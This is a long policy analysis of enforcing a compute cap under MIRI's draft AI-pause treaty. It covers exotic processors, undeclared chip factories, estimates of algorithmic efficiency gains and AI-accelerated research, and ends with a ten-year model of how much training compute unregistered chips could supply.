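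The theorem has limited relevance to AI. Text and images are far from random, and the quantum algorithm for factoring numbers depends on a hidden regularity that random strings almost never have. The theorem concerns how often an algorithm reads the data, not how long it computes between reads. It also covers only yes-or-no answers, whereas training produces billions of numbers, and it allows square-root savings. A drafter can cite it against the idea that quantum computers speed up everything exponentially, but it does not prove that they could never help train a model.

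Quantum computers are in any case far too small for large training runs. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 physical qubits, and Google used it to show that building one reliable qubit from more physical ones can reduce its errors. IBM's 2025 plan is to have a machine in 2029 with 200 reliable qubits that can complete 100 million operations in one calculation. An H100 performs that many in a ten-millionth of a second. The two kinds of operation are not equivalent, but each quantum operation would have to replace 10 million billion ordinary ones for such a calculation to match a training run at MIRI's cap.

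For the same reason, there is no meaningful way to convert a quantum computer's capacity into H100-equivalents. A register could instead record the number of reliable qubits and the number of operations the machine can perform before an error ruins the result. Monitoring should be fairly easy while the machines remain rare and expensive. Many need refrigerators, made by only a few companies, that cool the chip to within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. Other designs trap atoms with lasers in a vacuum and don't need these refrigerators, so inspectors would have to track sales of complete machines too. Satellites would not help find them, because a quantum computer uses far less power than an AI data centre.

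### Computing inside the memory

Analogue in-memory chips avoid fetching weights by keeping them where the calculation happens. Each weight is stored as the electrical conductance of a tiny cell. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. Currents that meet in one wire add up, so the array calculates a weighted sum, much as a photonic grid does.

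IBM's Hermes chip has 64 arrays of 256 by 256 cells. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give its efficiency as 9.76 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with about 2.8 for an H100 at 8-bit precision. It takes 127 nanoseconds to produce each result, which for arrays of this size works out to about 66 trillion operations a second, or 0.03 H100-equivalents. It can store 4.2 million weights, so a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 2,400 chips. The chip is better suited to running a finished model than to training one, because training changes every weight at each step, and writing to these cells is slower and less exact than reading them.

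A less radical approach puts ordinary digital circuits inside memory chips. Patel and Singh consider this the most promising near-term remedy for the limits memory places on language models. One such product, from the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, performs only a trillion operations a second but reads its own memory at a terabyte a second. It would take nearly a thousand of these chips to match an H100's operations per second, but only three or four to match its memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a chip generates text. A register based on operations per second alone would therefore badly understate their capacity to generate text during reinforcement learning. Rahman's limit on total memory would probably apply to a large collection sooner. Established memory companies are also likely to make these chips, which would keep production within the supply chain that inspectors would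 watch.

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Their artificial neurons stay idle until they receive enough signals and then send a brief pulse, which saves energy when most of them are silent. Patel and Singh describe Darwin Monkey, a Chinese machine that has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion connections on 960 chips and draws about 2,000 watts. It has roughly as many connections as a model trained at MIRI's cap has parameters, but this does not indicate how fast it could train such a model. FLOP is a poor measure here too, since the amount of work depends on how many neurons fire. An assessor could time the machine on a standard training task and compare it with an H100.

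Language models for these chips remain small. SpikeGPT, the first to generate text entirely with pulses, had at most 216 million parameters, and Patel and Singh estimate that the largest demonstrated models are a hundredth to a thousandth the size of those in everyday use. Some neuromorphic chips can learn on their own, but mostly simple tasks. BrainChip's Akida, a low-power chip for small devices, falls within MIRI's definition because it is made at 28 nanometres, the oldest process the definition covers.

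### Ordinary chips from factories outside the register

Making conventional AI chips in an unmonitored factory would require no scientific breakthrough. The chips can train models with existing software, and FLOP counts mean the same thing on them as on any GPU.

Scher and colleagues think the present supply chain would be hard to copy in secret. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and perhaps two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. They acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain already produces notable AI chips. As a party to the agreement, China would have to open those factories to monitoring. The danger would come from an undeclared production line or from a factory in a country that had not joined.

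Even a small hidden line could matter. A standard wafer, the silicon disc on which factories make chips, holds about 60 chips the size of an H100. Suppose a hidden line processed 100 wafers a month, a tiny number by commercial standards, and half the chips worked. It would make 36,000 working chips a year. If an older process limited each chip to a fifth of an H100's speed, the line would add about 7,000 H100-equivalents a year, seven times as many as in the earlier example of diversion from registered factories. Running at 40 per cent utilisation, the chips made in one year would reach MIRI's cap in about four days.

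The manufacturing process need not be very advanced. Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, was made at 28 nanometres and performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. By the draft's formula, about 22 of these chips equal one H100. The TPU could run models but not train them, and its memory was slow, but it shows what a simple design can do with an old process. A similar chip made at 40 nanometres would be slower but fall outside the draft's definition, so the 28-nanometre threshold leaves a gap for ordinary electronics as well.

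Fast memory would be the hardest part for a hidden producer to replace, which is why the draft's factory monitoring includes it. Building a plant also takes years and requires hundreds of specialised machines, very pure chemicals and skilled staff. Scher and colleagues expect this to be slow and hard to hide. Converting part of an existing factory would be quicker and harder to notice, because the building, deliveries and engineers would already be there for legitimate reasons.

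### Which could matter first

The dates in this ranking are judgements about when each type of processor could supply a few hundred H100-equivalents of useful training computation outside the register. They assume that companies continue to develop these processors. Restrictions on chip design would slow that development.

| Rank | Type | Can it train large models? | When it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
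| 1 | Ordinary chips from unmonitored factories | Yes | At once if an existing line goes undeclared; three to five years for a new plant |
| 2 | Computing in or near memory | Not alone; useful for generating text | Around 2030 for reinforcement learning |
| 3 | Photonic | Only toy problems so far | In the 2030s; earlier for running models |
| 4 | Neuromorphic | Only small models so far | In the 2030s, if methods of training improve greatly |
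| 5 | Quantum | No known useful method | Unlikely within ten years |

In-memory chips rank above photonic ones because they are further along in development. Electronic versions already handle realistic tasks as complete systems, and memory companies can make the digital kind in their existing factories. Photonic processors rank above neuromorphic ones because they perform the same matrix operations as GPUs, so developers could use them without inventing new kinds of model. Photonic processors are also the type most likely to need reassessment soon, because Q.ANT plans to start selling them in 2027.

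The relative ranking of photonic and neuromorphic chips could easily change. A good reason to move photonics up would be a photonic core that trained a model with even 100 million parameters, at a measured speed and without a GPU doing most of the computation. A comparable reason to move quantum computers up would be an algorithm that gave much more than a quadratic speedup in training ordinary neural networks, counting the time to load the data and read out the weights.

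## Allowing for algorithms that need less computing power

A better training method helps an evader as much as extra chips do, and inspectors cannot find it by counting hardware. The margin formula includes this as the algorithmic gain, and estimates of its growth range from about 1.5 to 60 times a year. Because the gain compounds, the assumed growth rate affects the margin over ten years more than any other number in the formula.

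### How researchers measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of computation yields. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from models of different ages. They collect each model's quality score, training compute and date, and fit a formula that predicts the score from compute and date. If, for example, the score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute and by 5 points for every year at the same compute, a year of progress raises the score as much as using 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times as much compute.

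Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well they predict standard collections of text. Their formula is roughly

loss = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the date in years. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The formula treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and training tokens than it really has, multiplying N by a factor that grows at rate n and D by a factor that grows at rate d. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d.

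The fit implies that the compute needed for a given quality halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which most people round to 3. A later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the range to between 1.5 and 64 times a year, according to Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

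Ho and colleagues also estimated the value of the transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models. They let the formula predict a lower loss for transformers and calculated how much more compute an older design would need to make up the difference. They estimated 7.2 times as much (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

These numbers are imprecise estimates of past progress. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues never observed a gain even half that large between two actual models. Developers were improving their methods and buying more chips in the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods on a given date. Epoch AI reports researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could make the estimate much too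 high or too low.

### Faster estimates from recent models

Later work that scores models on tests of ability mostly finds faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts models that took different tests on a single scale. Its main method gives a 6-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and two alternatives give 10-fold and 20-fold gains.

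MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at models that reached some level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. For each level, it fits a line to the records from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median estimate is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. It forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

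Trend lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that if this pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million. Its own best guess, which includes improvements in post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

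The MIRI analysis measures "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the computing power needed for a capability falls after someone has first reached it. This is the right measure for estimating when a small group could reproduce a model that exists today. It is less suitable for estimating when a training run at the cap could produce something new, because developers who are catching up can learn from the leader's published methods and train on the leader's outputs.

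### Why small runs gain less

Experiments give lower rates than surveys of released models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from a small transformer to measure how much computing power each one saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to the transformer itself, they gave a 7.9-fold saving, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and other changes brought the total to about 76, far below the 22,000 estimated from released models.

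Much of the missing gain appears only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. At 10^15 FLOP the transformer was about 6 times as efficient, and at 3 × 10^16 it was already 26 times as efficient. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got the following gains since 2012:

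- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and amount of text
- 2.6 times from the other changes they counted

The product is about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total could be as low as 20, or about 1.3 times a year. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters.

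If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what earlier studies called algorithmic progress came from growth in compute. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a modern transformer's lead over the LSTM seems to grow by 63 per cent a year, even if nobody changes the transformer's design. A cap would end this kind of progress, because the largest lawful run would stay the same size.

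However, MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is 77 times the budget for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain of 3,360, so a run at the cap already gets most of the benefit of methods that work best at scale. The finding is more reassuring about what someone could train on a single chip in a few weeks.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring progress at fixed compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) combined the public training recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data were worth 12 times as much compute, and six years of better models were worth 3.7 times as much. The newest recipe and the newest data together were worth about 15 times as much, or 1.57 times per year.

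That is close to the 50 per cent a year that Rahman assumed for a pause. But it comes from years when nobody restricted research, and from runs a hundred-thousandth the size of MIRI's cap. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and synthetic data written by other models. So 50 per cent a year is a reasonable guess for a pause that slows research considerably, but too low for one that only limits compute.

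| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | New small runs, methods of 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to large runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many tests of ability | 6 | 2–50 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
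| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 (forecast) |

The ranges cover different kinds of uncertainty. The narrow range for the small runs reflects only the noise in that experiment, not uncertainty about whether the result holds for larger models.

### How fast the thresholds would have to fall

If a capability needs a times less computation each year, a threshold has to fall just as fast to keep its meaning. The number of years until it has fallen by a factor R is

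t = ln R ÷ ln a

R is 16 if the registration limit is to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to a single chip. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, this takes 2.77 ÷ 1.10, or about 2.5 years. The same formula gives the time until a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would match a much larger run of today, with R as the larger run's compute divided by the cap.

Today's largest training run is probably bigger than that of Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, but companies now seldom publish the figure. A rough guess for Anthropic's 2026 model, Mythos, is 10^27 FLOP, based on the long-term trend and the number of chips the company has. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

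| Gain per year | 16-chip limit falls to 1 chip | Run at the cap matches 5 × 10^26 | Run at the cap matches 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.8 years | 15 years | 17 years |
| 2.1 times | 3.7 years | 8.4 years | 9.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 5.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |

The updated frontier makes little difference. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, matching even a frontier of 5 × 10^27 would take 7.8 years, about two years longer than matching Grok 4. The rate of progress matters far more. At 10 times a year, the registration limit would be out of date soon after governments had finished their first registers.

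The last two columns may also be too comforting, because a strong model can need far less compute than the biggest run. Scher and colleagues note that many near-frontier models of 2025 used only slightly more than the cap. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Grok 4's total. A run at the cap could match it once algorithms became 5 times more efficient, which would take a year and a half if efficiency grew 3 times a year and four years if it grew 1.5 times a year. Magic's 2026 model matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro using about a sixth of the compute allowed by the cap.

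Inspectors cannot enforce a limit of one chip in any case. *The Closing Window* suggests that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's speed, so algorithms would have to become about 96 times more efficient for one card to do the work of 16 H100s. That would take 4.2 years if efficiency tripled each year and 11 years if it grew 1.5 times a year, although the card's small memory would limit the size of the model for longer.

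### Gains that training totals miss

Most of the estimates above are based on pre-training, because developers publish little about how much compute they use afterwards. This omission matters for a pause because anyone could try to improve models that have already been released.

In a 2023 survey listed by Epoch AI, a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more pre-training compute would have. The best-known recent example is the training of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the training compute. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its research, describes this as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

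MIRI's draft caps the post-training of older models at 10^23 FLOP. Anthropic once estimated informally, without giving reasons, that post-training becomes 3 times as efficient each year. If so, in about two years 10^22 FLOP would achieve what 10^23 achieves today. Sixteen unregistered H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in a week, without needing approval.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Teachers that already exist would still be available under a pause, and the usual count of training FLOP includes only the student's run.

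But distillation reduces the computing power needed for an existing capability and does little to create new ones. A student model trained at the compute cap could approach the best model it can learn from, but would then need another source of progress. A drafter who worries about existing capabilities spreading should therefore use the high catch-up rates. The lower rates are more suitable for capabilities that no model has yet.

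Developers can also get more from a finished model by using more computation for each answer, which training caps don't count. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 200 billion FLOP per token. Sixteen H100s running at 10 per cent of their maximum speed could generate nearly 700 million tokens a day, enough for almost 7,000 answers of 100,000 tokens each. *The Closing Window* notes that a dangerous amount of this computation might require so many chips that it could happen only in monitored data centres. Whether this is true depends on the model, and even 16 chips can already generate a lot of text.

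These gains overlap with some of the yearly rates. Epoch AI's rate of 10 times a year already includes post-training, so multiplying it by another 10 for reasoning would count the same progress twice. A separate allowance for reasoning is justified with a rate based on pre-training, such as Ho and colleagues' 2.7 times a year.

Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open models, adjusted for falling hardware prices, to estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given test score about threefold a year. A fixed group of unregistered chips could therefore run steadily more capable models, as long as somebody is still allowed to develop those models.

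### Whether a cap would slow research

Researchers have to test new methods by training models, so a limit on compute might slow the discovery of methods that save compute. Barnett (2025) examined this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which lists 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the original experiments used.

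Many of the 36 innovations took very little computing power to develop. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could repeat in under two hours. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently. About half would have been possible with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with no more than eight H100s.

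Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But Barnett's count of innovations leaves out failed experiments and the later, larger tests that convinced companies to adopt an idea. It also gives every innovation equal weight, so the half that needed more compute could have supplied most of the gain. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully.

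The experiments are also getting bigger. The compute used for innovations that needed real training grew about 2.5 times a year, and Barnett's trend reaches a median of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. MIRI's cap would not forbid such a project, because it limits each run, not the total. But 1,000 chips would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could see the work.

Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to expect a slowdown. If the most valuable methods look unremarkable in small tests, researchers without large computers may never recognise them. Epoch AI quotes a developer of GPT-4.5 who similarly said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. By contrast, *Rethinking LLM Advancement (2025)* distinguishes advances that depend on compute from those that don't, and argues that the second kind alone can keep improving models at low compute,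 even under strict hardware controls.

Both sides could be right, but about training runs of different sizes. A cap of 10^24 FLOP prevents anyone from testing ideas at 10^27, so it should slow the discovery of methods that work only at that scale. Those methods would be of little use under a pause. Someone who wants better models at 10^24 never needs an experiment larger than that, and companies have already learned from bigger runs which of today's methods scale well.

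The shortage is more serious for an evader with few chips. In two years, 16 H100s can perform one run at the cap or a hundred experiments of 10^22 FLOP, but not both. Such a group would do better to copy methods from open research than to look for its own, so if a pause left research unrestricted, the published results would help evaders much more than their own experiments could.

### What AI-assisted research shows

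AI systems now do part of this research, and a pause that permits inference would let them continue. The best evidence on how much they help comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and interviewed staff there. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

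METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The AI systems worked mainly as assistants. In a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stresses that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

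Other, weaker evidence points the same way. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this would mean output per researcher had more than doubled, if the code is as good as before, but adds that colleagues disagree. Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) thought AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a speed-up for individuals is not the same as a speed-up for the company.

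If capability grows twice as fast, the yearly gain from algorithms can much more than double. Suppose a company's training compute grows 5-fold a year and its algorithms improve 3-fold, so its effective compute grows 15-fold. If progress doubles, effective compute grows 15 × 15 = 225-fold in a year. If physical compute still grows 5-fold, algorithms must supply the other 45-fold. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 7-fold. These inputs are illustrative, since Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report, and METR warns that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Still, a drafter should not treat 3-fold a year as a safe upper limit on algorithmic gains.

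METR studied a company whose supply of compute was still growing, so its finding does not establish what would happen under a cap. Even when compute grows no faster than before, researchers can run larger experiments and benefit from methods that need scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, automating research would produce a stock of good methods that offer little benefit until larger training runs become possible.

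Under a cap, the AI models that do research would also improve more slowly. At Anthropic, each new model helps to build the next. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models are behind the gains METR describes. A cap would let the company keep using such models but forbid it from training larger successors. Research could continue at twice its former speed without accelerating much further, unless post-training made the models better at it. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that judgement, and Anthropic was not under a cap, which would be a bottleneck.

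In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

METR's finding does show that existing AI can already speed up the search for better methods in a well-equipped laboratory. *The Closing Window* adds that a model good enough to automate research could drive algorithmic progress through inference alone. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. If one existed before the pause began and its weights had leaked, limits on human researchers would lose much of their effect. Algorithmic progress of threefold or more a year seems more likely to continue under a cap in this case than in any other.

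### Steady progress and sudden jumps

Steady progress gives inspectors time to react. Efficiency rises by about 30 per cent in three months if it triples each year, and by about 80 per cent if it grows tenfold. The draft's tests of approved models would reveal the trend in time to lower the thresholds.

A new method can use up years of the buffer below the frontier at once. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer brought a gain of 7.2 times, which equals 1.8 years of progress at 3 times a year. If a pause had slowed progress to 1.5 times a year, the same gain would equal nearly five years of progress, and the upper end of their interval, 45.7 times, would equal more than nine. As a pause slows ordinary research further, such jumps make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

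Jumps seem to account for a large part of past algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of progress on a logarithmic scale. They describe long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of design. But the transformer's full value emerged over years, as developers built larger ones. A similar method might look harmless in a run of 10^20 FLOP and show its full value only in runs near the cap.

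Statistics are slow to pick up changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a marked one only in 2017. They caution that their data are too sparse to detect smaller shifts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, but detecting it took about two years of scores on either side. Forecasters do not do much better. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

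Tests cover only the models that developers submit, and the developers of a hidden run would not submit theirs. A method that needs only two hours on 16 H100s also leaves little for an inspector to find. Companies already keep their best methods secret. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by saying that the details could show others how to go faster. Once a method is public, nobody can withdraw it, and *The Closing Window* classes algorithmic progress and new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse.

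A drafter can allow for jumps in algorithmic efficiency separately from the yearly rate of improvement. Three gains as large as the transformer's would together cut the computing power needed about 370-fold, which fits within the 500-fold gap between MIRI's cap and Grok 4 if nothing else improves in the meantime. The registration limit leaves much less room, because after one such gain, two or three chips could do what 16 did before.

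## A ten-year estimate with numbers

Unregistered chips break down over the years, but better algorithms let the surviving ones do more. A drafter has to put both effects into the margin formula, along with the other factors, to see which is stronger. The calculation below is an illustration, because nobody knows how many chips would escape the register or how fast algorithms would improve under a pause.

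### The calculation

Suppose one owner controls 10,000 unregistered H100-equivalents at many small sites and uses them all for a single training run that lasts a year. At 16-bit precision, 40 per cent utilisation and 40 per cent distribution efficiency, the first run amounts to

10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The physical computation, which counts against the cap, is 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP.

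If a share f of the chips fails each year and algorithms become a times as efficient each year, a run that starts t years later has an effective compute of

5 × 10^25 × (1 − f)^t × a^t.

The table uses losses of 15 per cent a year and leaves out failures during the run. Including those failures would lower every figure by about 8 per cent.

| Algorithmic gain per year | First year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
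|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 1.5 times | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| 3 times | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^29 |

All these figures are above MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. In the first year, the pool takes about a week to pass the cap. Even if algorithms don't improve, after ten years it could still support a run ten times the cap. How soon the pool reaches the frontier depends on how fast algorithms improve. It matches Grok 4's training run after nine and a half years if they improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, and after two and a half years if they improve by a factor of 3 a year.

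Earlier sections give better values for two inputs. Newer chips can train at 8-bit precision, which doubles their speed, and Meta's failure data suggest losses of at most 9 per cent a year. With both changes, the first run reaches 10^26 FLOP. After ten years, the figures are 4 × 10^25 without algorithmic gains, 2.2 × 10^27 with gains of 1.5 times a year and 2.3 × 10^30 with gains of 3 times a year, all about four times as high as before. The pool matches Grok 4 after about five years with the slower algorithmic gains and a year and a half with the faster ones.

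The other inputs can stay unchanged. An efficiency of 40 per cent is reasonable for about 100 sites with 100 chips each. Utilisation of 40 per cent is reasonable for a competent owner, although the volunteers who trained Covenant-72B managed only 22 per cent. An algorithmic gain of 1.5 times a year is reasonable if the pause slows research considerably, or 3 times if it doesn't affect research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's guess of 4 times a year, which is close to the higher rate.

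### The break-even rate

The pool's reach stays constant when a × (1 − f) = 1, or a = 1/(1 − f). With losses of 15 per cent a year, a is 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18, so the reach grows if algorithms improve by more than about 18 per cent a year and shrinks if they improve by less.

| Chips lost each year | Break-even algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 9% | 10% |
| 15% | 18% |
| 25% | 33% |

Even the lowest estimate of past progress, 57 per cent a year, is well above all of these. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year, a research ban would have to cut their continuous growth rate by 85 per cent to bring the gain down to 18 per cent a year.

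Inspectors can raise the break-even rate by seizing chips, which shrinks the evader's pool just as chip failures do. If 15 per cent of the chips fail each year, inspectors would also have to find 22 per cent of the survivors each year to cancel a yearly algorithmic gain of 1.5 times, and 61 per cent to cancel a gain of 3 times. New chips lower the break-even rate. Once a steady supply stops the pool from shrinking, any algorithmic progress increases what the evader can train.

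### Which input matters most

With a gain of 1.5 times a year, the first set of inputs gives 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP after ten years. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

The largest pool size comes from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for joint American and Chinese control of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent of today's 55 million H100-equivalents would be 825,000. *How to Catch a GPU* reaches a similar number with a different method. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, and the paper projects that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

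| Input | Range | Effective compute after 10 years | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic gain per year | None to 3 times | 1 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^29 | 59,000 |
| Chips at the start | 1,000 to 825,000 | 5.7 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^28 | 825 |
| New chips diverted each year | 0 to 100,000 | 5.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^29 | 270 |
| Hidden factory from year 5 | None, or 7,000 H100-equivalents a year | 5.7 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^27 | 14 |
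| Chips lost each year | 25% to 5% | 1.6 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^27 | 11 |
| Distribution efficiency | 0.15 to 0.8 | 2.1 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 | 5 |
| Number format | 16-bit to 8-bit | 5.7 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 | 2 |

Over ten years, algorithmic progress matters far more than anything else, but in the early years the number of chips matters most. The gap between no algorithmic progress and a threefold gain each year is a factor of 3 after one year and 243 after five. It takes about six years to exceed the 825-fold range in pool size. At the start of a pause, inspectors therefore reduce the risk most by finding chips. Restrictions on research matter more the longer the pause is meant to last.

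Diverted production also deserves more attention than the failure rate of old chips. The table's highest value, 100,000 chips a year, is roughly CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024, when no pause was in force and chipmakers did not have to track every chip. If smuggling continued at that rate during a pause, there would be more than half a million unregistered chips after ten years, however few there were at the start.

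An exotic processor would change the result much less than a hidden factory for ordinary chips. If 10,000 of Lightmatter's photonic processors could train models and joined the pool in the tenth year, they would add 660 H100-equivalents, about a third of the pool's remaining computing speed.

The table omits faster rates of algorithmic progress because they give absurd results over ten years. At the 20-fold yearly gain that MIRI expects for catch-up progress, the pool would reach 10^38 FLOP in the tenth year. A drafter can use catch-up rates for a year or two, but not for ten.

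### How such an estimate goes wrong

**Factors that depend on each other.** The formula multiplies its factors as if they were independent, but a larger pool usually needs more sites, which lowers efficiency. If an owner keeps 100 chips at each site, a tenfold larger pool raises the result only about sixfold, and going from the original 10,000 chips to 825,000 raises it about 30-fold instead of 82-fold.

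Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the length of task that an AI model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In their model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms, and they conclude that this task length must grow in proportion to the growth of compute. If so, it is inconsistent to forecast constant or shrinking compute alongside the algorithmic progress of the boom years. They call their experimental evidence limited, and they assume that AI does not keep improving itself through software alone.

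**Gains measured on the largest runs.** *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a straight line to relate capability to the logarithm of training compute. Better algorithms could raise the whole line, which would help all developers equally, or make it steeper, which would help developers with more compute more. The paper's main estimate assumes that the whole line rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. In that case, no rate of algorithmic progress could make up for the loss of chips, so there would be no break-even rate.

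This error is more serious for small groups than for the pool in the example. The pool's first run uses a quarter as much physical computation as Grok 4's, so methods that work at the frontier should work for it too. A single group of 16 chips performs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year and may gain much less from them.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline. The yearly gain of 63 per cent over the LSTM disappears when Gundlach and colleagues use an ordinary transformer as the baseline. Progress during a pause would be measured from the methods available at signing, so long-run averages that start from older designs may overstate it.

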